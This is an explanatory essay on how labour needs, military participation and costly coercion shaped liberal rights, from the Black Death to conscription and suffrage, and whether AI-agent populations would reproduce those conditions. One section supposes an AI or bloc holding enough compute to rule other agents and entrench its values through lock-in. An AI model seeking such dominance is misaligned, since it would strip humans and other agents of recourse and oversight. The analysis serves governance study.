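# Material conditions behind human liberalism and whether AI societies would share them

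## The claim that liberal rights depend on material conditions

Liberal rights protect individuals against rulers and other people. They cover personal freedom, property, contract, speech, a fair trial and a say in government. Through most of recorded history, few people had many of these rights. One common explanation is that they spread mainly because of ideas, such as religious dissent, Enlightenment philosophy and reformers' campaigns. Some historians, economists and philosophers instead attribute their spread mainly to material conditions, meaning facts about production, weapons or costs that make it advantageous to grant or respect rights. In this account, rulers conceded rights because they needed their subjects' labour and military service, because individuals were roughly equal in force, and because holding people down took a lot of resources.

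The material explanation of liberal rights may also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act on their own. If many such agents come to work, trade, compete or govern among themselves, they will form an AI population. Its members' protections against one another may then depend on whether the population reproduces the conditions under which humans gained theirs. Developers train these systems on human writing, which is full of liberal ideals, but the material explanation casts doubt on whether ideals would be enough to secure those protections.

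### Civil rights, the vote and toleration

Liberal rights may not all have the same cause. The economists Mukand and Rodrik (2017) divide them into three sets in *The Political Economy of Liberal Democracy*. Property rights protect owners against expropriation and mainly benefit the wealthy. Political rights guarantee free and fair elections whose winners set policy, and they mainly benefit the majority. Civil rights guarantee equality before the law, which Mukand and Rodrik define as the absence of discrimination when the state provides justice, security, education or health. They mainly benefit the ethnic, religious or ideological minorities who would otherwise lack this protection.

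In their account, mass democracy came from a bargain between elites and the large popular groups that industrialization, world wars and decolonization had mobilized. Elites gave these groups the right to vote, and the new voters accepted limits on how much they could take from the rich. Minorities had neither money nor numbers, so they lacked leverage, meaning anything a ruler needs that a person or group can withhold or destroy. Neither side of the bargain had much reason to grant them equal treatment.

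A formal model supports this. In it, each group benefits from its income and from a public good that comes in different types, such as schooling in one language or another. A group benefits less from the good the further its type is from the one the group prefers. A majority in power can choose to provide only its preferred type and so keep more of the benefit. But a majority that must share public goods with a minority gains less from taxing the rich, so an elite facing a very poor majority may favour civil rights to keep taxes lower. In the benchmark version, all three sets of rights survive together only where income inequality is mild and identity divisions are weak.

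Regimes combine these sets of rights in different ways. In an earlier draft, Mukand and Rodrik (2015) class Britain before the late nineteenth century as a "liberal autocracy", where people had property and civil rights but most men could not vote. They describe most of today's democracies as having elections but weak civil rights.

Toleration, or letting people of other faiths live and worship in peace, may have yet another history. Liberalism grew partly out of opposition to discrimination against religious minorities, as Mukand and Rodrik point out, and in Britain, France, Germany and the United States it was established before the mass franchise. The theory that rulers grant rights because they need workers and soldiers explains the vote far better than it explains the toleration of a sect of a few thousand people. If toleration has a material cause, it is more likely to be the burden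 that persecution places on rulers.

### Three conditions

Rulers depend on mass labour and soldiers. A king whose revenue comes from farms and whose safety comes from infantry has a reason to treat a great many people well, because they could stop working or fighting for him. A restaurant owner with one good cook has the same reason to pay wages honestly when another restaurant across the street is hiring.

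Rough parity is a state in which a few people together can stop any one individual. For example, the biggest of four flatmates could take food from any one of the others, but he doesn't, or not for long, because the other three can change the lock while he is out. Weapons shift this balance. In *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, former Bank of England official Paul Tucker cites Aristotle's remark that the arrival of hoplites, heavily armed infantry, gave more people political standing in a Greek city.

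Coercion is costly when forcing people to obey uses up much of what their obedience yields. A parent can keep a teenager at a desk all evening only by sitting there too, and even then can't make the teenager think. Work that needs care or initiative is similarly hard to force, while work that an overseer can count at a glance is much easier.

The conditions have different effects, and one without the others can work against liberal rights. A ruler who needs labour and can easily coerce workers has a motive to enslave them, because labour scarcity raises the value of owning a worker as well as the wage a free worker could ask. Rough equality in strength between individuals gives little protection against an organized army, even if no soldier is stronger than a peasant. Tucker's notion of resistance, which covers any action or refusal to act that lowers the returns to ruling, gives a common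 measure for the conditions.

### Origin, persistence and justification

The question of why people have rights can be about what brought those rights about, what keeps them in place, or what justifies them. Writers on the subject often answer only the first and then write as if they had answered all three.

The conditions that help a democracy survive may differ from those that create one. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that economic development made existing democracies more stable but did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies. Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, used data going back to 1820 and found that income does predict regime change over twenty years, though it does so poorly from one year to the next. He estimates that an authoritarian state with an income of $10,000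 per head is 69 percentage points more likely to adopt at least minimally competitive elections within two decades than one with $1,000. A democracy's estimated chance of still being one after twenty years rises from about zero at $2,000 to near certainty at $10,000. These survival estimates come from a linear model with 123 observations, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact probabilities at either end.

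Treisman argues that the delay occurs because development only predisposes a country to democracy, while a disruptive event, most often a change of leader, sets off the transition. All these studies measure income, which only loosely reflects the three conditions, since a country can grow rich without its rulers needing their subjects more.

A right can outlast its cause. Suppose a king grants the vote to recruit soldiers. After the war he no longer needs recruits, but any minister who tries to take the vote back faces voters, judges have built careers on enforcing election law, and a generation has grown up thinking of voting as ordinary. Tucker attributes a similar idea to Hume, that norms begin in the mutual advantage of people able to harm each other, and that people then come to hold some of them as values. Tucker adds that free-riders never go away, especially when technology changes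 the balance of power. Entrenchment like this can delay the loss of a right, but nobody has shown for how long.

The reasons people adopted liberal rights do not settle whether those rights are justified. If a historian proved that landlords gave up unfree labour only because it had stopped being profitable, it would not follow that the labourers had no claim to freedom while it was profitable, or that landlords may restore it if guards become cheaper. A sceptic can reply that if people came to believe in rights because the belief was profitable, the belief is poor evidence that anyone has them. That is a fair objection, but it does not affect arguments from suffering, autonomy or fairness, which do not depend on why people came to believe in rights. Nor does a sound moral argument for rights predict what a ruler with no use for his subjects will do. Only strict contractarians, who take justice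 to consist of the terms that self-interested people would accept for mutual advantage, have reason to resist this separation of causes from justification, because on their view a large shift in power can change what justice requires.

### Garfinkel's argument, and von Knebel's

Garfinkel (2021), a researcher in AI governance, gives the clearest short statement of the general argument in his blog essay *Is democracy a fad?* He asks whether democracy will be any more common a thousand years from now than it was in the year 1000. By "proper democracy" he means a state in which voters choose the most important figures at least indirectly, a large part of the population can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally.

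Garfinkel starts by noting that states appeared about five thousand years ago and that dictatorship has been the standard form for nearly all the time since. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries, then lost it. The modern rise of democracy has lasted about two hundred years, with a period of major backsliding in the middle. Trends of that length can reverse. Europeans, for example, took up witch-hunting in earnest early in the sixteenth century and had all but abandoned it by the early eighteenth. Other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. Garfinkel gives examples of both kinds but doesn't count either, so his statement that such trends "often" reverse is an impression.

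For the mechanism, he draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain the vote as a concession that elites make under threat of revolt. An agrarian elite has strong reason to fear voters, because peasants can divide its land without much loss and it cannot move the land elsewhere. An industrial elite has less to fear, because factories lose output if someone breaks them up and it can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. It also profits from an educated workforce, so it gets some benefit from tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, refusing reform becomes more dangerous, because workers crowd into cities, mass armies arm commoners, and a strike or riot does damage all along a supply chain.

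Garfinkel argues that automation would undo this. Once machines do everything more cheaply, human labour would lose nearly all its value, and strikes and refusals to serve in the army would no longer put pressure on anyone. Automated policing would make protest less threatening. A large class living on welfare payments would have strong reasons to demand redistribution, and schooling that class would no longer make the elite richer. On this view, democracy thrives in the period between industrialization and full automation. In the terms used above, Garfinkel predicts the end of rulers' dependence on labour and soldiers and a steep fall in the cost of coercion. Rough parity plays little part in his argument.

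He warns that theories of democratization are very hard to confirm, that industrialization cannot explain why India is a long-standing democracy and China a dictatorship, and that the framework ignores culture. He also says he has not read very much about democracy. Automation could also help democracy, because if output grows enormously, an elite that gives up half of it may feel the loss less. He first estimated an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy in a thousand years, assuming at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. After readers commented, he lowered it to 65 percent, a number he calls "mostly made-up". The forecast rests more on the historical rarity of democracy than on automation, and that rarity is a fact about states, not about the foragers who lived before them.

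Garfinkel's argument has two limits when applied to AI populations. He writes about elections, and his forecast does not cover property or personal freedom. He also notes that his argument requires beings that have political power but no longer play a major role in production. He allows that these might be humans or software emulations of brains, and he has less confidence in the analysis for less human futures. In a society of AI agents, the agents would do the producing, so they would not automatically suffer the loss of economic usefulness that he fears for humans.

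Five years later, von Knebel's literature review *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) took the argument further by separating the rise of democracy from its survival. It attributes the rise to economic growth that narrowed inequality, rulers' need for large armies, and the rising value of educated workers. It attributes survival to better economic performance, success in war, and better handling of information than central planners could manage. Von Knebel then considers how AI would affect each factor. The informational advantage seems most likely to disappear, since AI could let an autocrat centrally process the kind of data that overwhelmed the Soviet Union. The other factors suggest two paths to decline. On the economic path, inequality gives elites more to lose from redistribution while their need for workers falls. On the military path, automated forces replace citizen armies and make revolts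 easier to put down.

Von Knebel disagrees with Garfinkel about the fear of revolt, which he thinks is unlikely to have been the driving force behind democratization. His evidence is that heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007, yet it took NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. Defenders of the theory answer that rebels don't need rough parity with the government, or even the ability to win, if crushing them would be burdensome enough. The evidence on guns also seems thin because crowds and strikes can threaten a government without them. The paper concentrates on transitions that leaders initiated or eased and sets revolutions aside, which was bound to make popular force look less important.

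The author raises a good objection to the labour condition. Mass schooling pays off decades later and spreads its gains over the whole economy, so no single factory owner had much reason to support it. The need for labour can change policy only if it gives policymakers a reason to act. The author concedes that democracy is too young to supply much data, and that small samples and confounding factors weaken any generalization.

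### How AI agents differ, and who might rule them

An AI agent is, roughly, a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Whoever holds the file can start a copy with the same initial abilities and goals as soon as a machine is free, while raising a new human worker takes most of two decades. Hardware therefore limits the number of agents of a given kind, and an operator can replace one that refuses to work. Copies may also work together toward a shared goal with less bargaining than human allies need.

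Developers can edit an agent by training it further. A lord who wanted docile peasants had to watch, pay or frighten them, whereas a developer can try to remove an agent's inclination to disobey, though the methods are imprecise and changing one trait can affect others. Human conspirators could talk and think in private, but operators can record everything an agent writes and inspect the computation inside it, even if researchers understand only part of what they see there.

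An AI agent's power also grows with its compute, the hardware and running time it needs to exist and work. More compute lets it run more copies, work faster or deliberate longer on a hard problem. Differences in strength between humans are small by comparison. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lists global scalability among the reasons AI's effects could differ from those of earlier automation.

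How these features affect rights depends on who controls the copying, the editing and the hardware. If humans own the agents, as they do now, the agents' rights among themselves are whatever their owners find useful, such as rules for contracts between one firm's agents and another's. The owners need the agents' labour badly, but this gives the agents little leverage while an owner can retrain or replace any agent that objects. Ownership would also change politics among humans. In an interview that Qureshi wrote up, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could remain in form but lose their effect on an elite with vast AI workforces.

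Alternatively, one AI or bloc may rule the rest because it holds so much compute that the others could not stop it even together. There would then be no rough parity, and weaker agents would have whatever rights the ruler's goals led it to grant. Those rights could be generous. Whether good or bad, they could also be permanent because of lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer displace the rulers or their values. Garfinkel makes this point about human governments, arguing that machines that enforce the law and count votes could protect either democratic or dictatorial institutions from meddling.

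Agents may instead own themselves and compete. Each would control its own file, decide who may copy or alter it, and pay for compute out of its earnings. This arrangement most resembles the human past, since an agent could quit a bad employer, bargain, or join others in self-defence. It would still have to rent or own the machines it runs on, and if it rented them, their owner could switch it off. One arrangement could also turn into another. Owners might free their agents, and competition among free agents might end with one of them in charge.

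## Labour after the Black Death: freedom in western Europe, serfdom in the east

The Black Death, the plague that crossed Europe between 1347 and 1351, is the best-known test of the idea that rulers grant rights to people whose labour they need. It killed an estimated 30 to 60 percent of the population but left fields, barns and tools intact, so land became plentiful and workers scarce. Many of the survivors were serfs, peasants who owed their lord unpaid work and could not leave his estate without permission. If the need for labour were enough to win people rights, serfs should have gained them wherever workers were scarce. They did in western Europe, where lords demanded less of their peasants and real wages stayed higher for about 250 years (Gingerich and Vogler 2021, *Pandemics and Political Development*). But east of the river Elbe, in Prussia, Poland and beyond, lords tightened serfdom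 over the following three centuries.

### Why English wage controls failed

English lords resisted higher wages. Edward III's government issued an ordinance in 1349, and Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351. These laws set pay at pre-plague levels, required able-bodied people without land or a trade to accept work, and punished workers who left before their term ended. Special justices fined offenders, but wages still rose.

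One likely reason is that each landowner gained by breaking the wage laws. A lord who had lost half his tenants could offer the next lord's men an extra penny a day rather than let his wheat rot. Gingerich and Vogler describe wage controls as a cartel in which lords agree not to poach each other's workers, and argue that the temptation to cheat grows with the number of deaths. Guarding workers also becomes more expensive per head when there are fewer of them, because a patrol or a court costs nearly the same for fifty people as for a hundred. In their theory, lords can therefore keep or even harden serfdom after a mild loss of population, but a severe loss forces them to give it up.

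### Domar's hypothesis and Brenner's objection

Two centuries later, Russian landowners also faced a shortage of workers, and their government managed to stop peasants from moving, which England's could not. The economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published in 1970) starts from this case, drawing on the historian Kliuchevsky's account. Moscow fought long wars from the late fifteenth century and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land and expected peasants to support them. But peasants were free to move, and after the middle of the sixteenth century many left for newly conquered territory in the east and southeast. Landowners competed for those who stayed, and the soldiers pressed the government to stop the movement. Russian peasants had been free before 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs.

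Domar argued that when good land is free, nobody will work for a landlord for less than he could make on his own farm. Competition between landlords pushes wages up to that level, which leaves the landlords almost nothing. He concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers, but few landlords living off rent. The American South and Russia had plenty of land and a landowning class, but their workers were not free.

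Western Europe around 1300 had free peasants and landlords but little spare land. Domar argued that population growth there had pushed wages so low that a free worker cost little more than a serf and gave less trouble, so owning people became pointless. Peasants could be free "provided they stay poor". The same condition might apply to workers who can be copied, as in the economy Robin Hanson imagines.

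Domar recognized that free land cannot cause serfdom by itself, because without a government willing to stop peasants moving, it produces independent farmers. Serfdom can also persist after land has run out. He admitted that his hypothesis was of little value for England after the Black Death, when land was suddenly abundant and serfdom failed to return. He considered whether lords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He then suggested that lords were too divided to push the government into effective action, because estates had lost different shares of their peasants and only the worst-hit lords wanted workers to be free to move.

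In a 1976 essay, the historian Robert Brenner generalised this difficulty, arguing that scarcity alone explains neither outcome because population fell in both halves of Europe while serfdom declined in the west and grew in the east. His objection also applies to the historians who credited scarcity with ending serfdom. According to *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, a VoxEU column on Bohemian serfdom, they argued that the plague improved peasants' outside options, meaning what they could get by leaving, because farms stood vacant and town workshops needed workers. Brenner thought the outcome depended on the relative power of lords and peasants. Villages in western Germany had long managed common land and fought their lords over rents, while in the east lords had led the settlement of new land and villagers had less practice in acting together.

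Brenner's comparison is imperfect because the two regions did not suffer the same shock. The plague reached the eastern parts of central Europe late and killed fewer people there, and the labour shortage that worried Russian landowners came from later migration and war. Even so, the Russian case shows that a labour shortage can lead to serfdom.

### A model in which scarcity works both ways

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines the two effects of scarcity in a model of one employer and one worker, here a lord and a peasant.

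In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the lord first decides how much to spend on coercion, or "guns", which includes guards, friendly courts, confiscated papers and anything else that makes leaving dangerous. He also offers a contract with a wage if the harvest is good and a punishment if it fails. The peasant can refuse and run, in which case she gets her outside option minus the harm the guns do to her on the way out. If she stays, she chooses how hard to work, and her effort sets the chance of a good harvest. The lord cannot order a given level of effort, and he cannot fine her because she has no money, so he has to motivate her with the wage and the punishment.

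He offers just enough to keep her from running. The wage after a good harvest is then

w = ū − g + e(a),

where ū is her outside option, g is the quantity of guns, a is the chance of a good harvest, and e(a) is the premium that makes her willing to work hard enough to reach that chance. If c(a) is what the effort costs her, the premium is (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a), and it rises with a.

Each unit of guns cuts the wage by one unit, but the lord saves that unit only when he has to pay the wage, which happens with probability a. He has to pay more often when his peasants work harder, so guns then save him more. He buys guns until the last unit costs as much as it saves. Anything that makes him want more effort, such as a higher grain price, therefore also makes him coerce more.

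A better outside option has the opposite effect. In the model, a lord hires fewer guards when his peasants have somewhere else to go. Keeping a peasant then costs him more, so extra effort from the peasant is less profitable. He asks for less of it, pays the good-harvest wage less often, and gets less use out of his guards.

When workers are scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises. This makes a good harvest more valuable and encourages coercion, as Domar expected. Scarcity also raises wages outside the estates, which improves workers' outside option and discourages coercion. The net effect depends on whether scarcity adds more to the value of a good harvest or to the outside option.

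A small example with invented numbers shows each effect winning. Suppose the lord can run his estate in one of two ways:

- A mild regime has a 50 percent chance of a good harvest, an effort premium of 7, and 5 units of guns that cost him 1.
- A harsh regime has an 80 percent chance of a good harvest, an effort premium of 15, and 8 units of guns that cost him 3.

Before the plague, a good harvest is worth 30 and the peasant's outside option is 8. Under the mild regime, her wage is 8 − 5 + 7 = 10. The lord keeps 20 from a good harvest, which comes half the time, so he averages 10 and has 9 left after paying 1 for guns. Under the harsh regime, her wage is 8 − 8 + 15 = 15. He keeps 15 from a good harvest, which now comes four times in five, so he averages 12. Guns cost him 3, which also leaves him 9, so he has no reason to prefer either regime.

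| Situation | Value of a good harvest | Outside option | Lord's profit, mild | Lord's profit, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 30 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Scarcity, strong towns nearby | 31 | 11 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Scarcity, weak towns and strong grain exports | 34 | 8 | 11 | 12.2 |

With strong towns nearby, the peasant's outside option rises by 3 and the harvest's value by only 1, so the lord chooses the mild regime. Her welfare is her outside option minus the guns, or 11 − 5 = 6. With weak towns and strong exports, the lord chooses the harsh regime and her welfare is 8 − 8 = 0, even though her work has become more valuable.

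Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western and eastern Europe differed in roughly this way. Eastern towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted eastern grain. They call this explanation plausible but do not test it against data. Their main model leaves out much of what mattered in England and Russia. In the model, employers do not bid for one another's workers, and each pays for his own coercion, whereas real lords relied on the state. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that a full account would need to explain how employers cooperate and win the laws they want. Brenner could accept the whole model and still argue that the lords' success or failure in doing this decided the outcome.

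### Plague deaths and German votes

Gingerich and Vogler looked for effects of the plague more than five hundred years later. German-speaking Europe suited this study because death rates varied widely, from about 10 percent in Nuremberg to more than half in Bremen, and because no central state had wiped out local institutions. They scored each place's exposure by adding up the recorded death rates of towns, weighting nearby towns much more heavily than distant ones. They compared these scores with results in the 397 electoral districts of the German Empire. Their controls included how urban each area was in 1300, its elevation, and its distance from ports, rivers and medieval trading cities.

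The Conservative Party defended the privileges of landed nobles. In 1871, its vote share was 10.6 to 14.1 percentage points lower in districts with a Black Death exposure score one standard deviation higher. Land was also more equally distributed in those districts, and voters and candidates disputed fewer elections. In July 1932, the Nazi vote was 3.4 to 8.8 points lower in the more exposed counties, although the gap in 1930 was under 3 points.

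Gingerich and Vogler also checked some of the steps in between. Prussian counties with more exposure had fewer large estates in 1816 and fewer farm servants a few years later, which fits an earlier decline of serfdom. Among 325 towns, those with heavier losses were more likely to introduce local elections between 1300 and 1500, though usually only men who owned property could vote. This last result is shakier than the others, because adding controls left data for only 86 towns, and the estimate then lost statistical significance in one of the five versions of the score and nearly lost it in another.

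A more serious problem is that the exposure score largely measures distance from the centre of the epidemic, and the least exposed districts cluster in the east. The east differed from the west in other ways that could have produced large estates and Conservative voters, including the history of settlement that Brenner stressed and the grain trade that Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to. Gingerich and Vogler report that their main results hold when they control for Prussia and when they compare places within smaller regions, which reduces this worry but cannot remove it.

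The death rates also come from towns, while most serfs lived in the countryside. And the Conservative Party ran no candidate in 21 of the 67 government districts, so part of the gap in votes reflects where the party organized. Gingerich and Vogler count that absence as part of the plague's effect, since the party needed large estates to succeed. Their findings fit the view that a severe labour shortage weakened serfdom, but do not show that it would have done so where lords were strong and serfs had no towns to flee to.

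### Work that force does badly

Some workers have leverage even when they have nowhere to go, because careful work is hard to force. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea compared supervision and pain with ordinary rewards as ways to get people to work. He distinguished jobs that mainly need effort from jobs that mainly need care. An overseer can weigh the cotton each person picks, but he cannot easily tell how closely a groom has watched a horse, and a frightened groom may do the job worse. Fenoaltea used this difference to explain how owners in antiquity and the Americas managed slaves in different trades, and why they freed some of them.

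Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for the same pattern, which doesn't depend on how fear affects the mind. In their model, a lord has more reason to coerce a peasant who becomes more productive on his estate. She therefore avoids learning skills that are useful only there, and instead has reason to learn skills that would earn her a living elsewhere. Coercion thus discourages peasants from gaining the estate-specific knowledge that careful work often requires.

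Either explanation predicts better treatment for skilled workers, but not necessarily rights. An owner may give a trusted steward good food, money and a promise of freedom, and still be able to sell him. Owners' need for careful work also protects only the workers who do it. Much of the labour on the eastern grain estates was ploughing, reaping and carting, which an overseer could check.

### The need for an outside option

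English and Russian landowners both needed labour, so they had the same motive to keep their peasants from leaving. In England they competed for workers despite the law, and peasants could find a vacant farm or a better master. Russian peasants had similar choices for a time, because the great magnates favoured free movement and lured them from smaller estates with privileges and protection. Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars around 1600 weakened the magnates, and the peasants lost their support. Labour was still scarce, but the landowners who needed it now had the power to stop peasants from leaving.

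Escape is also worth less to a worker if it leads to another lord who uses force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this as the chance that a runaway ends up with a second coercive employer. The higher that chance, and the more guns other lords hold, the less she gains by leaving. Coercion on each estate therefore makes coercion more profitable on the others.

Peasants could also resist without leaving. In 1381 English rebels marched on London and demanded an end to serfdom. Richard II promised it, then withdrew the promise once the danger had passed, but serfdom in England still withered over the following generations. Historians who follow Brenner give much of the credit to tenants who refused dues and labour services together, while others give it to tenants who left. Tenants did both on the same estates, so historians cannot separate the effects by studying England alone. Russian serfs in 1650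 had far less opportunity to do either, however badly their masters needed them.

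## Wars that needed soldiers and taxpayers

In Russia, the need for soldiers helped turn peasants into serfs, because Moscow paid its soldiers in land and then tied peasants to it. Those soldiers were a small minority of the population. But a ruler who needs most men to fight has to arm the people he would otherwise repress, and find the money to equip and feed them. Several writers argue that such rulers granted rights, above all the vote, in exchange for soldiers and taxes.

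### Andreski's military participation ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the argument measurable in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a population that the state uses for war, and he expected inequality to fall as the ratio rose. If ten armoured horsemen defend a district of a thousand people, the ratio is 1 percent, and the horsemen can take more or less what they like from the other 990. If defence takes two hundred men with pikes, the ratio is 20 percent, and a lord who doubles the rent may face an armed revolt.

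A more equal society may still be unfree, since a ruler can make his subjects equal without giving any of them rights. Andreski also thought it mattered how easily rulers could suppress revolt and how strictly soldiers obeyed. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he saw modern states moving towards mass mobilization under strict subordination, and expected this to concentrate power and deepen social divisions. He doubted that even the United States would keep its liberal traditions if it came to dominate the world.

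### Athens, Rome and the world wars

In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth write that wartime governments short of men "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books).

Athens is their first main example. Its power rested on a navy, and each warship needed about 170 rowers, most of whom were too poor to buy armour. An anonymous Athenian pamphlet of the fifth century BC argued that the poor deserved their large share of power because they rowed the ships. In an interview for NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Ferejohn says that only about 12 percent of the population, all native men, had full citizenship, though their political rights were broad. Rome relied on infantry instead and enlarged its army by admitting more people to citizenship.

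Cleisthenes' democratic reforms came in 508 BC, a generation before Athens built its great fleet, so the rowers may have deepened the democracy but cannot have started it. Foreigners and slaves also rowed, usually without getting the vote. But when Athens ran short of crews in 406 BC, it freed the slaves who rowed at the battle of Arginusae.

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that medieval armies built around heavy cavalry had little use for peasants, and aristocrats kept power to themselves. Gunpowder brought back large infantries, and from the eighteenth century the major powers drew on the whole population. Modern democracy, they argue, needed wars that took both manpower and money, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017). The poor gained political inclusion and the rich kept their property, much as in the bargain Mukand and Rodrik describe.

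The world wars are the second main example. Before 1914 about two in five British men could not vote, and men serving abroad risked losing the vote because they no longer met residence rules. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from 19. In the United States, the military began actively recruiting Black soldiers only midway through the Second World War, when it ran badly short of men, and Ferejohn and Rosenbluth note that Black voters became more valuable to politicians afterwards. Most Black southerners could not vote until the 1960s, so if military service won them that right, it did so only after twenty years.

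### Taxes that need consent

Rulers also needed money, and the people who had it could often keep it from them. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government seeking revenue may gain by deferring to the policy preferences of the citizens it wants to tax, and that citizens get better terms the more easily they can move their assets.

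An example with invented numbers shows why. A king wants a tenth of the wealth of a landowner and a merchant, who each have £100. The landowner cannot hide a field, so he pays £10. The merchant can ship £70 of his goods to another port, so the king collects only £3. The king also has a trade restriction that brings him £4 in fees and costs the merchant £9. If he drops it in return for honest payment of the tax, his income from the merchant rises from £7 to £10. The merchant pays £7 more in tax but saves £9, so both gain. The king has a reason to offer this deal because the merchant can move his goods, but he has no reason to offer the landowner anything, since the landowner already pays the full tax.

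A parliament can make such deals regular, and the history of parliaments in western Europe motivated the model. The model also explains why early parliaments represented so few people, since people with nothing to tax gain no influence in it. Bates and Lien point out that it gives insight into the limits of democracy as well as its origins, because it identifies which parts of the private sector can gain control over policy.

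A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network disputes the link between bargaining power and parliaments. In medieval France, local resistance and bargaining limited what the crown could take, and no central assembly as effective as England's Parliament emerged. The English crown subdued its magnates early and drew them into national finance, which gave them an interest in overseeing it together. If this is right, people strong enough to refuse a tax, like the merchant in the example, may use their leverage to win an exemption only for themselves.

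### How railways made mass armies possible

The argument about soldiers applies only when rulers need very large armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied when thirteen great powers needed them between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, soldiers could march to a battlefield, but their food had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Railways removed that limit, and the telegraph let generals command larger armies. Late in the twentieth century, precision weapons let governments strike from a distance with fewer men.

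In the working-paper version of their study, Onorato and colleagues (2012) compare army sizes across 443 country-years of war, allowing for fixed differences between countries. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were about 2 million larger on average. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of under 2 percent in earlier centuries. After 1970, around when cruise missiles became effective, that share fell by about the same amount. The French Revolution made no detectable difference across the thirteen powers studied. Even in France, the army peaked at 2.7 percent of the population under the Revolution and Napoleon, against more than 15 percent in the First World War.

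Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Private companies owned most of the early lines, and states that nationalized their railways tended to build fewer new ones, which makes it less likely that the relationship arose because governments that wanted large armies built more track. The evidence on cruise missiles is weaker because few great powers fought after 1970 and the relationship disappears if the two world wars are left out.

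Railways also changed who served. Conscription is much older, and France used it as early as 1636, but wealthy men could usually buy a replacement or claim an exemption. Universal conscription spread with the railways. Democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population under arms than other great powers. This may be because voters are more willing to fight, or because governments gave the vote to people they had already called up.

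### Large armies without votes

Early gunpowder armies are a problem for the claim that infantry soldiers win political rights. Louis XIV had 362,000 soldiers in the Nine Years' War of the 1690s, nearly 2 percent of the French population, and gave them no say in government. Recruiters looked for men poor enough to accept bad pay, and officers punished desertion severely. Rulers with money could also hire foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch army and over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several late battles of the Thirty Years' War. Because these states could buy soldiers, the people who supplied the money had more leverage than those who fought.

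Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, although many wealthier men still avoided service. King Frederick William III promised a representative constitution in 1815, while mobilizing against Napoleon, but never delivered it. Prussians got one only after the revolution of 1848, and from 1849 until 1918 Prussia weighted their votes by the taxes they paid. A poor veteran therefore had far less influence than a rich man who had never served, which fits the argument about taxpayers much better than the one about soldiers. The German Empire did let all men over 25 vote for its parliament from 1871, but the chancellor answered to the emperor.

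The Soviet Union is the hardest case for this argument. It put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War, and its citizens had the right to vote throughout, but elections had only one candidate. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth accept that dictatorships can raise vast armies through fear, economic benefits and national pride. They add that these regimes unintentionally honored democracy by claiming to be a better form of it. That claim did not protect Soviet soldiers from their government.

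### Conscription and the vote in the statistics

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested two explanations of why conscription might spread the vote. If governments grant the vote to compensate men for compulsory service, it should go to men, most often during a war, when service is most dangerous. If governments instead fear that armed men might turn on them, conscription should lead to democratic reforms of all kinds, especially just after a war, when soldiers are home and no longer fighting a foreign enemy.

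Ingesson and colleagues used data from 1817 to about 2000 and left out country-years in which all men could already vote. The remaining 1,371 included 47 extensions of the vote to new social classes. Conscription made an extension more likely only in wartime, and it had no detectable effect on transitions to democracy or on votes for women. This supports the view that rulers extended the vote to compensate people for their service rather than out of fear. The findings also fit Prussia and the Soviet Union, where mass service did not make rulers answerable to the people who served.

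With only 47 extensions, a few countries could drive the result. The timing is also hard to interpret because the study measures its explanatory variables a year before the outcome, so a reform in 1919 may count as following wartime conscription in 1918, although the soldiers were already coming home. An earlier study by Stephan Pfaffenzeller, which mostly compared countries at a single point in time, found no effect of conscription on democracy. For Europe between 1820 and 1938, *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found "some evidence" that war prompted suffrage reform and stronger evidence that the threat of revolution did.

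### Votes for women

Few governments conscripted women, yet many gave them the vote around the world wars. Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that twentieth-century countries that fought abroad were more than twice as likely to extend the vote to women afterwards. His evidence suggests that the causes were national unity, ideological fervour and a wish to impress other countries. Compensation for military service could explain a few cases, such as Belgium, which in 1919 gave the national vote to widows and mothers of men killed in the war, while other women had to wait until 1948.

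Women's war work, another possible source of leverage, is a poor explanation for who got the vote and when. Britain's 1918 law gave the vote only to women over 30, though many munitions workers were younger. French women also worked in the factories, but the French Senate blocked women's suffrage until the next war. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, without a mass war.

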